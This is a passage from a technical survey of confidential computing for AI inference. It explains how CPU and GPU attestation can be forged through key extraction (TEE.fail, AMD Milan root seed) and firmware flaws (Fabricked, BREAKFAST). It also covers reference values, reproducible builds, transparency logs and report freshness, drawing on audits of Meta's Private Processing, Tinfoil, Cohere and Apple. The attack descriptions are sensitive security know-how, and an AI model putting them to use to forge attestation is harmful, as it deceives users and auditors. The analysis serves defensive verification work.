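Blackwell, the generation after Hopper, adds encryption to NVLink. NVIDIA says its HGX B200 and B300 systems support confidential computing across up to eight GPUs. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) describes encrypted PCIe and NVLink connections. *Confidential LLM Inference* says Blackwell also encrypts the GPU's memory, but NVIDIA's summary mentions only NVLink.

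In NVIDIA's tests of a 397-billion-parameter Qwen model on a B300 system, confidential mode reduced throughput by 1.0% to 7.5%, depending on prompt length and the number of simultaneous requests. These are the manufacturer's figures for one model, but they suggest that providers can run large models this way without losing much speed.

NVLink encryption protects traffic between GPUs but doesn't tie their reports to a particular CPU. Intel's June 2026 documentation, which covers both the B200 and the H100, still describes separate CPU and GPU evidence. A forger with a CPU key could therefore present a genuine Blackwell report just as they could a Hopper one.

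Another planned feature, Trusted I/O, would let an approved GPU read and write the virtual machine's private memory directly over an encrypted PCIe link, so the driver would no longer have to encrypt data into a shared buffer. Before the GPU got this access, a protected component on the CPU side would authenticate it, check its measurements and pass the evidence to the virtual machine, which would make the final decision. This should make it harder for a hostile host to interfere with an honest machine, because designers would have fewer separate data paths to protect. Trusted I/O alone would not stop someone with an extracted CPU key, who could also sign a false account of these checks.

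The software that Gu and colleagues reviewed did not yet use Trusted I/O. Under version 590 of NVIDIA's driver, both Hopper and Blackwell still sent encrypted data through shared buffers. Linux gained its first support for encrypting the PCIe link and authenticating devices in version 6.19, in February 2026, and its developers planned to add more in later releases.

Less is known about Rubin, the generation after Blackwell. In May 2026, Red Hat (2026), which makes software for running confidential workloads, listed Hopper and Blackwell as supported "today" and Rubin as future support. Gu et al. and CENSUS both ran their security tests on H100s, so their results don't establish how well Blackwell or Rubin protects the link between CPU and GPU.

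## Forgery below the measured software: extracted keys and misled processors

A forged CPU report makes the weights digest and the GPU check worthless too. Measuring more software would not help, because the fault lies in the hardware and firmware that produce the signature. Extracted keys and misled processors both lead to valid signatures, but they require very different remedies.

### The keys behind an Intel quote

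Besides TDX, Intel offers an older kind of server TEE, SGX, which protects a single program, called an enclave. Quotes from both depend on the same chain of keys:

1. Intel keeps a root key, and its certificates lead from there to a key for each processor.
2. The processor's key is called the provisioning certification key (PCK). An enclave that Intel wrote and signed holds this key and uses it to certify attestation keys.
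3. Another Intel enclave, the Quoting Enclave, holds an attestation key and signs quotes with it.

Someone who copies an attestation key can sign any quote in the processor's name. Someone who copies the PCK can also create and certify new attestation keys without involving the Quoting Enclave. A verifier wouldn't notice, because the certificate shows only that the holder of the PCK approved the attestation key.

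Both enclaves run on the main processor and keep their working data encrypted in the server's ordinary memory. An attacker who can learn enough from that encrypted data can therefore extract the keys.

### How AMD ties a signing key to a patch level

On AMD machines, the secure processor signs attestation reports itself. It is a small, separate processor inside the chip, with its own internal memory and AMD-controlled firmware.

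Early versions of AMD's SEV gave each chip one signing key that never changed. An attacker could install old firmware with a known flaw, copy the key, and then sign reports that claimed to come from the latest firmware. AMD designed SEV-SNP to prevent this by changing the key with each security update.

Shen and Qin (2026), in *Insecure Despite Proven Updated*, explain how. When the machine starts, permanent code in the chip hashes the fused secret, or root seed, repeatedly, and the newer the firmware, the fewer times it does so. Version numbers run from 0 to 255. In simplified form, firmware with version number v receives

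s_v = H^(255 − v)(root seed)

where H^(n) means applying the hash function H n times. The chip goes through such a chain for the bootloader, the SEV firmware and the processor's microcode, so the final signing key depends on all three version numbers.

The stand-in hash function from the earlier examples multiplies by 7 and keeps the remainder after dividing by 997. Suppose version 5 is the highest possible and the root seed is 412. Applying the function repeatedly gives 890 for version 4, 248 for version 3 and 739 for version 2. Firmware at version 3 receives 248. From that it can compute version 2's seed, which AMD allows on purpose, but computing version 4's seed would require reversing the hash, which is infeasible with a real hash function. An attacker who takes over version 3 can therefore forge reports for version 3 and below, but a verifier that requires version 4 will reject them.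 An attacker who obtains the root seed can compute the key for every version, including those AMD has not yet released.

| Stolen secret | What the thief can sign |
|---|---|
| Intel attestation key | Any quote in one processor's name, using that key |
| Intel PCK | Any quote in one processor's name, using as many new attestation keys as the thief likes |
| AMD signing key | Any report in one chip's name, at one patch level |
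| AMD seed for one firmware version | Any report in one chip's name, at that version or an older one |
| AMD root seed | Any report in one chip's name, at any patch level |
| Intel's or AMD's root key | Reports from processors that don't exist |

A cloud provider can also load its own signing key into AMD's chips. The chip's key protects the channel used for loading, so according to Shen and Qin, the provider's key has the same security guarantees as the chip's.

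### TEE.fail: a key recovered from memory traffic

Chuang and colleagues made TEE.fail public in October 2025. The attack requires physical access to one server and control of its operating system. The researchers attached a device that records the traffic between the processor and its memory. They built it for under $1,000 with second-hand parts and a hobbyist's tools, while earlier work had put the cost of such equipment at about $170,000.

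Intel's server processors encrypt the traffic deterministically, so the same data written to the same address always produces the same ciphertext. An observer can therefore recognise when a value recurs without decrypting it. When an enclave computes a signature, the pattern of recurring values depends on its secret key, and the researchers worked out an attestation key from a single signing operation.

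Intel accepted this weakness so that SGX could protect more memory. SGX on personal computers used a stronger form of encryption, but it could protect only 512 MB. To support up to 1 TB in the server version, Intel gave up the checks that detect altered or replayed memory contents. Chuang and colleagues report that, according to Intel, no microcode update can change how current processors encrypt memory.

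Chuang and colleagues extracted a PCK from a machine with a fifth-generation Xeon processor and used it to certify their own attestation keys, which could sign any SGX or TDX report. The machine's status was "UpToDate", meaning it had all the current security updates. They believe this is the first complete extraction of an attestation key from a TDX machine with that status. Intel's notice about the attack also lists fourth-generation Xeon and Xeon 6 processors among the platforms concerned.

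The status doesn't cover the measurements, so Intel's own verification library also reports "UpToDate" for the forged quote the researchers published, even though its measurements are impossible.

Chuang and colleagues also tested what an attacker could do to real services. BuilderNet, which assembles blocks of transactions for the Ethereum blockchain, uses TDX so that its users don't have to trust the server operators. It handles millions of dollars a month. The researchers showed that a dishonest operator could extract BuilderNet's configuration secrets and trade ahead of its users without detection.

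They attacked the Secret blockchain without using an attestation key. They recovered one server's private key directly from the enclave using it, then used that key to obtain the master key that protects the whole network's data. Better protection for Intel's own enclaves would therefore not be enough, because an application's keys pass through the same memory.

Intel's notice links TEE.fail to two earlier attacks on SGX, both on third-generation Xeon servers with the older DDR4 memory. WireTap, by some of the TEE.fail researchers, also recorded encrypted memory traffic and matched recurring values. Battering RAM used a cheap device that redirected memory accesses while the machine was running, so checks made only at startup could not detect it.

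### What TEE.fail showed on AMD processors

Chuang and colleagues also attacked a server with AMD's Zen 5 processors and recovered signing keys from OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, while it was running inside a confidential virtual machine. They did not extract the attestation key or forge a report on that server.

After earlier attacks of this kind, AMD introduced a feature, present in Zen 5, that hides a virtual machine's encrypted memory from the hypervisor, but a device attached to the memory can still read the traffic. OpenSSL's code was written to take the same time whatever the key, which protects against timing attacks but not against this one.

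The result is weaker than the one on Intel, but it still matters for attestation. A server's report usually certifies a connection key that the virtual machine has created. An attacker who copied that key from memory could answer the client from another machine, and a genuine AMD report would still certify the key. Chuang and colleagues did not demonstrate this attack. It would be harder against Private Processing, which creates a new key for each connection, than against a server that keeps one key for months.

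AMD's attestation key is probably harder to extract through memory traffic, because the secure processor has its own internal memory. But the 2021 attack in *One Glitch to Rule Them All* extracted AMD's keys by disturbing the chip's power supply during startup. The attack worked on Milan, the first generation of AMD server processors with SEV-SNP.

### A root seed extracted with software alone

Five years later, Shen and Qin extracted the root seed from a Milan processor without touching the hardware. Their attacker controls the host's software and can replace the firmware stored on the motherboard, which an administrator can often do remotely. AMD's threat model includes attackers with both abilities.

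The attack combines two faults. AMD disclosed in 2021, without giving technical details, that the permanent startup code in these chips handles encrypted firmware incorrectly. Shen and Qin worked out how to use this fault to run their own code on the secure processor. They then found that AMD had protected the fused secret against reading but not against writing, and that an attacker who could alter the secret could deduce its original value.

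A Milan owner who has done this can forge reports for any firmware version. *AMD SEV-SNP* notes that AMD had patched the fault that lets the attacker in, and that AMD's method of deriving keys was not flawed. But nobody can change the permanent startup code in a finished chip, and an owner can reinstall old firmware. Verifiers were supposed to see the old version number and reject the report, but an attacker with the root seed can sign as the newest version.

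Shen and Qin reported the extraction to AMD in April 2026. Three weeks later, AMD replied that one of its experts saw no need for action, because the attacker must first exploit the flaw disclosed earlier. This answer is weak if anyone who reinstalls old firmware can still exploit that flaw, as the experiment indicates. The researchers tested one processor model, the EPYC 7413, and claim the result only for Milan. Their test doesn't establish whether later generations protect their seeds better.

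### Fabricked: a processor that wrongly reports success

In Fabricked, which Schlüter and colleagues presented at USENIX Security in 2026, the attacker controls the hypervisor and the motherboard's firmware but doesn't steal a key or have physical access to the server. Some motherboards accept only firmware signed by their maker, but SEV-SNP doesn't depend on this protection, and large cloud providers often design their own boards.

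A modern AMD server processor consists of several smaller chips joined by an internal network called Infinity Fabric. The motherboard's firmware sets up part of this network, because the board's maker knows which components are connected. AMD does not trust that firmware, so the secure processor checks the setup before it turns on SEV-SNP.

Schlüter and colleagues found two faults in this arrangement. The secure processor did not check that the network's settings were locked, and its writes to memory followed routing rules that the untrusted firmware could change. The attacker could therefore divert those writes while the secure processor was setting up the table that records who owns each memory page. Because the writes never reached the table, the hypervisor kept control of the table that was supposed to restrict it, but the secure processor still reported that initialisation had succeeded.

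Control of the table let the researchers forge the measurement. AMD's secure processor stores the launch digest in a page of memory that the table protects, so they could replace the digest of an altered virtual machine with that of a harmless one. This worked every time. Turning on debug mode in a running virtual machine took a few attempts but averaged only 1.6 milliseconds over 1,006 trials, and the virtual machine could not detect the failed attempts.

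The researchers ran the attack on one Zen 5 processor, the EPYC 9135. They had no suitable motherboard for older generations and did not want to risk damaging rented cloud machines. AMD's *SEV-SNP Routing Misconfiguration* (2026) lists the flaw as CVE-2025-54510 and describes it as affecting some Zen 5 products, but also includes fixes for the older EPYC 7003, 8004 and 9004 series. AMD scores the severity at 5.9 out of 10 and mentions only a possible loss of integrity, although the researchers could also read the victim's memory.

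AMD learned of the flaw in August 2025, sent fixes to server manufacturers in November and December, and published its notice in April 2026. A verifier can now require a minimum SEV firmware version, which is 29 on the EPYC 7003 series, 28 on the 8004 and 9004 series, and 5 on the 9005 series.

### BREAKFAST and other attacks on the same network

In *BREAKFAST*, Giersfeld, Schlüter and Shinde attacked Infinity Fabric in a different way. They made the secure processor a "confused deputy", a privileged component that an attacker tricks into misusing its privileges. The hypervisor sends it requests that look routine, but the resulting writes go to the chip's internal control settings instead of memory. The chip accepts these writes because the secure processor has the highest privileges on the platform.

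Fabricked causes the secure processor's writes to be lost, whereas BREAKFAST makes them land where they do harm. BREAKFAST used these writes to turn off the protection that keeps other devices out of a confidential virtual machine's memory. An attacker could then replace the launch digest, with the same consequence for a verifier as in Fabricked.

BREAKFAST seems the more serious of the two. According to XCA's *BreakFAST* (2026), the researchers' summary of the attack, it requires only hypervisor privileges, so the attacker doesn't have to replace the motherboard's firmware. Giersfeld and colleagues confirmed it on Zen 4 and Zen 5 processors. They overwrote the stored digest 100,000 times, at about a millisecond each, and the forgery always succeeded.

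The researchers trace BREAKFAST to three design faults. The secure processor uses its full privileges even for tasks that don't need them. The hypervisor can move the addresses of the chip's internal components so that they overlap with memory. The network then sends requests meant for memory to those components. Fixing any one of these faults should stop BREAKFAST, but the researchers recommend broader changes because they expect the same weaknesses to allow other attacks. XCA's *Staleus* (2026) describes a third attack on the connection between the secure processor and memory, which also lets a hypervisor forge attestation data.

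AMD (2026) disclosed BREAKFAST in a May bulletin as CVE-2025-61971 and CVE-2025-61972, and rated the second at 8.5. The fixes are in the same generation of firmware packages as those for Fabricked. But on 24 September 2026, AMD removed the patch levels from the bulletin, so a verifier can no longer use it to find which version to require. A machine that meets the minimum for Fabricked probably has the BREAKFAST fix too, but the revision leaves this uncertain.

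It is unclear whether Intel's processors have similar weaknesses. Schlüter and colleagues could not investigate because Intel doesn't document how it checks the corresponding settings. They cite a review of TDX in which Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for security flaws, considered malicious motherboard firmware and found no weakness. But the reviewers complained that missing specifications and source code made TDX difficult to evaluate.

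### Why a patch stops some forgeries and not others

The owner of a server whose firmware is still vulnerable to Fabricked can make it sign any launch digest, but the server signs with the key for its old patch level. It can't compute the key for the fixed version, so a verifier that requires the fixed version will reject its reports. If the owner installs the update, the attack no longer works.

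The same protection applies even if a firmware flaw exposes a key. AMD warns that an attacker might use one of the BREAKFAST flaws to run code on the secure processor, which might reveal the secret used to derive the current signing key. AMD's hash chain runs in one direction, so the attacker could not use that secret to sign as a newer version.

Requiring a higher minimum patch level doesn't stop TEE.fail. Intel's certificate for the stolen PCK describes a fully updated processor, so a higher minimum would reject honest machines along with the forger. The forger also no longer needs the original server. If a future update gave processors new keys, someone with physical access could presumably extract those too, since Intel can't change the memory encryption on current hardware.

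| Attack | What the attacker needs | What the attacker gets | Effect of requiring newer firmware |
|---|---|---|---|
| TEE.fail, on Intel | Physical access to any suitable server, and control of its operating system | A key that can sign any quote, on any computer | None, because the key comes from an updated machine |
| Root seed extraction, on AMD Milan | Control of the software and firmware of any suitable server | Keys for every patch level of that chip | None, because the attacker can sign as the newer version |
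| Fabricked | Control of the hypervisor and motherboard firmware of the server that produces the report | False reports from that server | Stops the attack |
| BREAKFAST | Control of the hypervisor of the server that produces the report | False reports from that server | Should stop the attack, but AMD's bulletin no longer gives a minimum version |

Against a stolen key, the remaining defence is to withdraw trust from that key, which is possible only once somebody knows about the theft.

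A patch also can't restore confidence in attestation reports that a verifier accepted earlier. Researchers told AMD about Fabricked eight months before AMD's public notice. A customer who accepted attestation reports from vulnerable machines in that period can't tell from them whether the measurements were true. Patches also fix only reported flaws. After three attacks on the same internal network, a verifier should allow for a fourth, even when a machine is fully up to date.

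### Whether physical attacks should count

Both vendors answered TEE.fail by repeating that such physical attacks are out of scope. AMD cited its technical paper on SEV-SNP, which includes a table of the attacks the technology is meant to withstand. The vendors designed these products for data centres, where they expect the operator to keep strangers away from the machines.

Chuang and colleagues accept that this is what the vendors promise, but object that many services use TEEs so that customers don't have to trust the operator. Schneier on Security's *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (2025) similarly describes a TEE as separating the company that runs the chip from the company that secures it. That separation fails if the operator can open the server and copy the key.

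The gap is widest in blockchain networks that anyone can join. These networks accept any computer with a valid attestation, wherever it is, so the operator may be a stranger with a server at home. Some of these projects had argued that physical attacks required a laboratory and expensive equipment, which is much harder to argue when the equipment costs less than $1,000.

An AI company that runs models on its own servers is in a similar position, because its guards protect the servers from outsiders but not from the company itself. A regulator who wants evidence against a dishonest provider would rely on hardware that its makers say isn't meant to resist someone in the provider's position.

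The distinction between physical and software attacks is also less stable than the vendors' statements suggest. Extracting the Milan root seed was out of scope when it required interfering with the power supply, but Shen and Qin later extracted it with software. They note that attackers can also carry out some memory attacks through software, which has led AMD to fix a few.

AMD's *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution* (2026), a notice from August, describes an attack that could let someone with physical access run code on the secure processor. AMD says the attack falls outside its threat model, but it released fixes as an extra precaution. It also lists a bit in the platform information that corresponds to the fix. On the EPYC 7003 series, the fix did not change the bootloader's version number, so a verifier that checks only that number can't tell whether a machine has the fix.

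Nothing comparable is available for TEE.fail. Chuang and colleagues say that encrypting a terabyte of memory without the determinism they exploited needs further research, and they expect attacks on memory traffic to remain possible for the foreseeable future. Since the attack was disclosed, some services have begun to check the hardware's location as well as the signature.

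## Reference values: what the measurements are compared with

A verifier can't conclude anything about the software from a digest unless it knows what the digest was computed from. For that, it needs a reference value from a source it has reason to believe. An attacker who can get the verifier to accept a false reference value doesn't need to forge a report.

### The values that one AI service needs

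| Component | What the verifier compares | Who can vouch for it |
|---|---|---|
| Processor firmware and microcode | Version numbers, against a minimum | AMD or Intel |
| Virtual firmware | The launch digest, or MRTD on Intel | Its developer, or the cloud provider on a rented machine |
| Kernel, command line and initrd | The launch digest, or measurement registers | The service's operator, and anyone who can rebuild them |
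| Container | Digest of its image and configuration | The operator, and anyone who can rebuild it |
| Inference software | Usually the container's digest | The same people; for open-source programs such as vLLM, the developers can vouch for the source code |
| Weights | Digest of the files, or the root of a hash tree | Anyone with a copy, if the weights are public; otherwise the owner and any auditors the owner admits |
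| GPU firmware and driver | NVIDIA's values for each version | NVIDIA |

An outsider has little choice but to trust chip makers for the reference values of their own firmware. On AMD machines the value is a version number rather than a digest, so a verifier relies on AMD to assign a new number for every important change. AMD did not do this on every processor for its August 2026 fix. The operator normally supplies the values for the kernel, the containers and the inference software. Outsiders can do the most to check these layers, which are also where a dishonest operator has the most to gain.

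A launch digest covers software from several sources, so a verifier can't look it up in a vendor's list. Someone who has all the parts must compute it. Tinfoil does this in public by committing a configuration file to a GitHub repository, where an automated workflow builds the release and calculates the measurements that the hardware should report.

### Manifests and their formats

A reference manifest, such as NVIDIA's for its GPU driver and VBIOS, is a file, normally signed, that lists acceptable values. In Private Processing, each value comes in a transparency proof, which Bakos Lang and colleagues describe as containing a digest, a timestamp, a namespace that identifies the kind of software or data, and Cloudflare's signature.

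Cohere publishes rules as well as values. On AMD machines, one policy file covers the CPU evidence and another covers the GPU evidence, and each release also lists the measurements of the approved workloads. Rules can express conditions that a list of digests can't, such as a minimum patch level. Each check's result includes a SHA-256 digest of the policy that the verifier applied. A customer can compare this with the digest of the published file to confirm that nobody substituted a more lenient policy.

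These formats differ, so a verifier needs separate code for each. The IETF is working on a common format, the Concise Reference Integrity Manifest (CoRIM), which would let different manufacturers describe their values in the same way.

A manifest also has to make clear exactly what went into each digest. Hess and colleagues found a gap here in how Meta hashed its models and system prompts (finding TOB-WAPI-19). These are directories of files. Meta hashed each file, put the results in the order of the file names, and hashed them together:

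D = SHA-256(SHA-256(file 1) || SHA-256(file 2) || …)

The file names determine the order of the contents but are not part of the digest. In the auditors' example, a directory holds one prompt for long conversations and another for short ones. An insider renames the long-conversation prompt to something the server ignores and gives its old name to the short-conversation prompt. The contents stay in the same order, so D doesn't change, but the server now uses the short-conversation prompt for long conversations.

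The auditors rated the risk as low and recommended hashing a single archive that preserves file names. Meta replied that these directories can't introduce unmeasured code, and it had not changed the method by August 2025. The reply is reasonable if the concern is leaked messages, but weaker for someone who wants to know which model is running. If a logged directory held two sets of weights, changing the file names could change which set the server loaded without changing the digest.

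### What a signature adds

A signature on a reference value shows who vouches for it. This is enough for a customer who trusts the signer and only fears an intruder, but it gives no assurance to an auditor who suspects the signer.

Private Processing brings in a second company, Cloudflare, whose signature certifies only that it logged a digest, not that it examined the software. Bakos Lang and colleagues note that Cloudflare's contract is with Meta and not with WhatsApp's users, so the arrangement ultimately relies on the harm Cloudflare's reputation would suffer if it helped to deceive those users. They also advise Meta to restrict who can submit software for signing, since anyone with that access can get a digest accepted as a reference value.

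Tinfoil signs the measurements through Sigstore, a public signing service for software, instead of using its own key. Sigstore issues a certificate to the GitHub workflow that calculated the measurements, so the signature ties them to a particular workflow in a public repository. Outsiders who can't repeat the calculation must still trust GitHub to have run that workflow correctly.

### Builds that outsiders can repeat

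A build is reproducible if anyone who compiles the same source code with the same tools gets exactly the same file. An outsider can then check a reference value without trusting whoever published it:

1. They download the source code and the build instructions.
2. They build the software on their own computer.
3. They compute the measurement that the result should produce.
4. They compare it with the published value and with the one in the attestation report.

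Ordinary builds rarely pass this test because compilers can insert the date into a program, tools may pack files in a different order each time, and a build script may download whichever version of a package is newest. Tinfoil says that it fixes every input in advance and that its virtual machine image is reproducible byte for byte.

A match establishes that the published source code produced the running program. Someone still has to read the code to determine whether it is harmless, and the build tools could still be compromised. Not every customer has to rebuild the release, because if one outsider does so and gets a different digest, they can publish the discrepancy for everyone else to check.

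Meta's images failed this test. The root file system mixed public CentOS packages with programs that Meta had compiled itself, and outsiders did not have all of the source code or a verifiable list of the components. The Trail of Bits auditors rated the problem high severity (finding TOB-WAPI-18). Hess and colleagues point out that changing one instruction in one program could create a backdoor, and a researcher looking for it would have to search the compiled code of an entire operating system. Such a search could easily miss a change like the malicious bootloader in their scenario, which compares only four bytes of each hash.

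They recommended that an automated process produce every digest that Meta submits to the log. Two people from independent teams should approve each submission, one responsible for the change and one for confirming that the digest came from the logged build. In the longer term, Meta should publish instructions for rebuilding the firmware, initrd and kernel from public sources.

By the end of the fix review, Meta had switched the machines that run the model to vLLM, which is open source. It built its other programs from version-controlled source code or checked them against version-controlled lists of digests. The auditors concluded that these measures helped Meta trust its own images but did not let outsiders verify them from source code, and they marked the finding as partially resolved. Meta said it was working towards more reproducible builds. In its October 2026 white paper, Meta commits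 to releasing binaries, which researchers can inspect but can't necessarily rebuild.

### Inclusion and consistency proofs

A provider could show auditors a clean release and run a different one for a particular customer. A transparency log is meant to expose this. The provider must enter every release in a public record that nobody can edit afterwards, and clients refuse software that isn't in it.

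Many logs store their entries in a hash tree like the one that protects Tinfoil's weights. The log's operator signs the root, which changes whenever someone adds an entry. The stand-in hash function from the earlier examples gives the following values for a log of four releases. The right-hand column shows a second version of the log in which the fourth release is malicious.

| | Public version | Version for one victim |
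|---|---|---|
| Digests of the four releases | 215, 540, 386, 729 | 215, 540, 386, 730 |
| Releases 1 and 2 combined | 319 | 319 |
| Releases 3 and 4 combined | 248 | 255 |
| Root | 459 | 508 |

An inclusion proof shows that a release is in the log. For release 3, the proof consists of two digests, 729 and 319. The client combines release 3's digest, 386, with 729 to get 248, combines 319 with 248 to get 459, and compares the result with the signed root. A proof for a log with a million entries needs only about 20 digests, so a phone can check it without downloading the log.

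A consistency proof shows that entries have only been added to the log. Suppose an observer saved the root, 319, when the log had two entries. The operator later supplies 248, and the observer confirms that 319 and 248 combine to the current root, 459, so the first two releases are still in the log unchanged. If the operator had altered release 2 from 540 to 541, the current root would be 606. With a real hash function, the operator could not find a value that combines with 319 to give 606.

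### Split views and witnesses

Neither proof stops an operator from keeping two versions of the log. The victim in the table receives the root 508, a valid inclusion proof for the malicious release, and a valid consistency proof from 319. Everyone else receives 459, with equally valid proofs. This is called a split view, and people can detect it only by comparing roots.

Witnesses make that comparison routine. A witness is an independent party that stores the last root it saw, asks for a consistency proof for each new one, and signs the new root only if the proof is correct. Clients accept a root only if enough witnesses have signed it. If there are n witnesses and clients require k signatures, any two groups of k witnesses have at least 2k − n members in common. With five witnesses and a requirement of four, an operator could get both 459 and 508 accepted only if at least three witnesses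 signed both. This assumes that all clients use the same list of witnesses.

Private Processing has no such protection. Cloudflare keeps a numbered sequence of entries, which it calls epochs, and signs and timestamps each one separately. Bakos Lang and colleagues objected that Meta's documents used the term "inclusion proof" for what was only a signature. Hess and colleagues explained in finding TOB-WAPI-27 that separate signatures allow Cloudflare to give one researcher a digest for an epoch and later give another researcher a different one. The two would notice only if they compared every epoch they had received, one by one.

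The auditors suggested a simple improvement, to make each epoch's digest depend on the one before:

D_new = SHA-256(D_old || T_new)

where T_new is the new entry. This works like extending a measurement register. Two researchers whose latest digests match would know that their whole histories match. For the longer term, the auditors recommended a hash tree. They classed the finding as informational, because collusion between Meta and Cloudflare was outside the scope of their review. Meta replied that deceiving users already requires two companies to cooperate and that later versions would rely less on trusting one outside party. According to Meta's October 2026 white paper, the log is still a simple one without a hash tree.

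A client must also check the right log. At the time of the audit, WhatsApp's app didn't check the namespace of a transparency proof, so it would have accepted software that Meta had entered only in a test log (TOB-WAPI-20). Few people watched the test logs, and more engineers could write to them. Meta fixed this before launch, and the app now accepts an orchestrator's base image only from the namespace reserved for it.

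### A logged release can still be malicious

A log makes a malicious release discoverable but does not prevent it. The Trail of Bits auditors held Private Processing to a standard they call "eventual transparency". Under this standard, Meta may run malicious code without breaking the design, as long as someone is likely to find it eventually. The log's deterrent effect therefore depends on outsiders who watch for new entries, obtain the software and understand it.

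Delays in releasing software to researchers weaken the deterrent. Meta releases its auditable software to eligible researchers, but it may hold back an image containing a security fix that is still under embargo, typically for up to 90 days and sometimes longer. Base images expire after about three weeks, so an embargoed image could go into service, handle users' messages and expire before any outside researcher could examine it. Its digest would remain in the log, and Meta would still have to give researchers the binary. Hess and colleagues recommended a fixed maximum delay. If an embargo made that impossible, an independent reviewer should examine the change and publicly report the result.

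Outsiders get only digests of the weights and system prompts. The 2025 audits describe a plan to let contracted reviewers examine the weights and prompts themselves under confidentiality agreements. Bakos Lang and colleagues wanted a precise procedure for those reviews. They also suggested depositing copies with a third party, so that someone could establish in a later dispute exactly what the servers had loaded.

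### Four services compared

Apple's Private Cloud Compute, which handles AI requests too demanding for the user's own device, differs from the other three services in that Apple makes the chips, writes the software, runs the log and supplies the devices that check it. In its 2024 security guide, Apple promised to log the measurements of every production release and to publish the software images within 90 days. It also released tools for running the server software in a virtual machine on a Mac, along with source code for some security-critical components.

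| Service | Where it publishes the values | What outsiders can rebuild or inspect | What they must take on trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private Processing | Cloudflare's log, in 12 namespaces | Binaries, for eligible researchers; no full rebuild as of August 2025 | Weights, system prompts, and the link between source code and binaries |
| Tinfoil | GitHub, with signed entries in Rekor, Sigstore's public log | Source code and configuration; by its own account, a full rebuild of the image | The servers' processor and GPU firmware; also the billing software, which doesn't receive prompts or answers |
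| Cohere, on AMD machines | Its public Integritee repository, with signed entries in Rekor | Policies and approved measurements; by its own account, a rebuild of its server code | Azure's firmware, unless they can match its digest to source code |
| Private Cloud Compute | Apple's own log | Binaries, and source code for some components | Apple's hardware, and the rest of the source code |

Tinfoil appears to give an outsider the most to check, because its source code, build process and expected measurements are all public. That is the company's own account, whereas two outside teams have examined Private Processing and published their findings. Cohere also shows attestation details in its web app, but warns customers not to rely on them as proof, because nothing ties the display to the customer's actual connection. A careful customer would take the reference values from the signed releases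 instead.

### Firmware that belongs to the cloud provider

A company that rents its machines may not be able to choose the first program in the loading chain. Cohere's AMD machines run on Microsoft's Azure cloud, where each virtual machine starts with Microsoft firmware called a paravisor. The processor measures the paravisor into the launch digest. The paravisor runs a virtual TPM, whose measurement registers record what loads afterwards.

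Cohere's policy fixes the expected values of five of these registers, which cover the boot chain and kernel, the disk's partition table, the container policy, the command line and initrd, and the operating system image. All five checks depend on the paravisor reporting correctly, since a malicious or faulty paravisor could report the approved values whatever the machine had loaded. Cohere tells customers to check that the paravisor's own digest is "one of the approved values". A customer who can't match that digest to source code has to trust Microsoft's account of what the firmware does.

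This matters less to a customer who suspects only Cohere, because Microsoft is a separate company, but much more to one who worries that the cloud provider might cooperate with a government or the operator. Meta and Tinfoil reduce the problem by choosing their own virtual firmware. Tinfoil uses a fixed version of OVMF, a common open-source virtual firmware, and publishes a signed record of each build.

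### The cost of accepting many versions

If a verifier accepts several versions of a component, an attacker can choose which one to run, so the policy is only as secure as the weakest version it accepts.

Private Processing illustrates the difference this makes. When NCC Group first examined it, the app accepted any base image that Cloudflare had ever signed. Meta then introduced a limit of 90 days, and by the end of the Trail of Bits review the limit for base images was three weeks. At one release a week, 90 days leaves about 13 acceptable images at any time, and three weeks leaves about three. If each image independently had a probability p of containing a flaw that the attacker could use, the probability that at least one of n images would do is

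P = 1 − (1 − p)^n

For a hypothetical p of 2%, this is about 23% with 13 images and 6% with three. Real releases share most of their code, so their flaws are not independent. But old releases are more dangerous than the formula suggests, because attackers can learn from each published fix what was wrong with the previous version.

An attacker has even more choice when components have separate versions. Meta allows different versions of a container to run on the same base image, which makes updates easier. If three versions of each are acceptable, an attacker can choose from nine combinations and pair the weakest base image with the weakest container.

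A policy can also be lenient about the platform. On Intel machines, Cohere's app shows an "OutOfDate" patch level as a warning rather than a failure. For sensitive work, it recommends reviewing the relevant security notices, which leaves the decision to customers who may lack the expertise to make it.

Tinfoil's router is stricter. It looks up the latest release for each model and sends requests only to machines that match it. This is harder for larger services, whose machines can't all update at once. Meta starts new virtual machines, redirects traffic to them and then shuts down the old ones, so both versions must be acceptable for a while. Accepting old versions beyond what an update requires mainly benefits attackers.

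### Values that arrive through the untrusted host

A verifier often receives its reference values from the machine it is checking. In Private Processing, the host gives the virtual machine the packages to load, their manifests and the transparency proofs. This is safe as long as the virtual machine checks the signatures with keys that the host can't change. Tinfoil relies on the same principle when it sends clients their verification material through its own caching servers. The clients already have AMD's root certificate and Sigstore's, so a caching server can withhold material but can't forge it.

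Hess and colleagues found that Meta's virtual machines originally did not check the GPU's attestation (TOB-WAPI-28). When Meta added the check, it built NVIDIA's manifests into the virtual machine's image, where the launch digest covered them. New GPU firmware or a new driver then required a new image. According to Meta's October 2026 white paper, Meta now downloads the reference values from NVIDIA in advance, and the host passes them to the virtual machine at startup. The virtual machine must therefore verify NVIDIA's signature, or a hostile host could supply values that match altered firmware.

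A hostile host could also supply a genuine manifest for an old version with a known flaw, and its signature would be valid. Meta limits this risk by listing, in the measured checking code, the permitted versions of the VBIOS and of the firmware for the switches that connect the GPUs. The auditors also suggested a transparency log for NVIDIA's manifests and certificates. Without one, outsiders cannot discover a manifest that NVIDIA, or someone with its signing key, has issued for a single target.

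## Freshness and binding to the connection

A report can match every reference value and still mislead a client, because it may be old or come from a machine other than the one answering the client. The client also needs evidence of when the hardware signed the report and of which machine is at the other end of the connection.

### Three ways to show that a report is new

RFC 9334 describes three ways to establish that a report is recent. The first is a nonce. A report that contains the verifier's nonce must be newer than the verifier's request if nobody could have known the nonce in advance. Vulners' *Keylime has a hardcoded attestation challenge nonce that allows replay attacks* describes how Keylime, an open-source attestation system, used a fixed nonce written into its code, which allowed someone with administrative access to a monitored machine to replay an old report. Nonces also require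 a separate report for every check, which takes up a busy server's time.

A machine can instead put the time in its report, and the verifier rejects reports above a certain age. One report can then serve many clients, but the verifier has to trust the machine's clock. The host normally sets a virtual machine's clock, so a hostile host could move it forward a month, collect a report, and present it a month later. An intruder who controls the virtual machine for a few minutes wouldn't need to change the clock, because an AMD processor signs any date placed in the free part of the report.

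With epoch values, a trusted party sends out a new unpredictable value at regular intervals, and each machine includes the latest one in its reports. The machines don't need synchronised clocks, and nobody can prepare a report for a future epoch. But an old report remains usable until its value expires. If a new value appears every ten minutes and verifiers also accept the previous one, to allow for slow delivery, a replayed report can be almost 20 minutes old. An attacker who can stop new values from reaching a verifier can replay even older reports to it.

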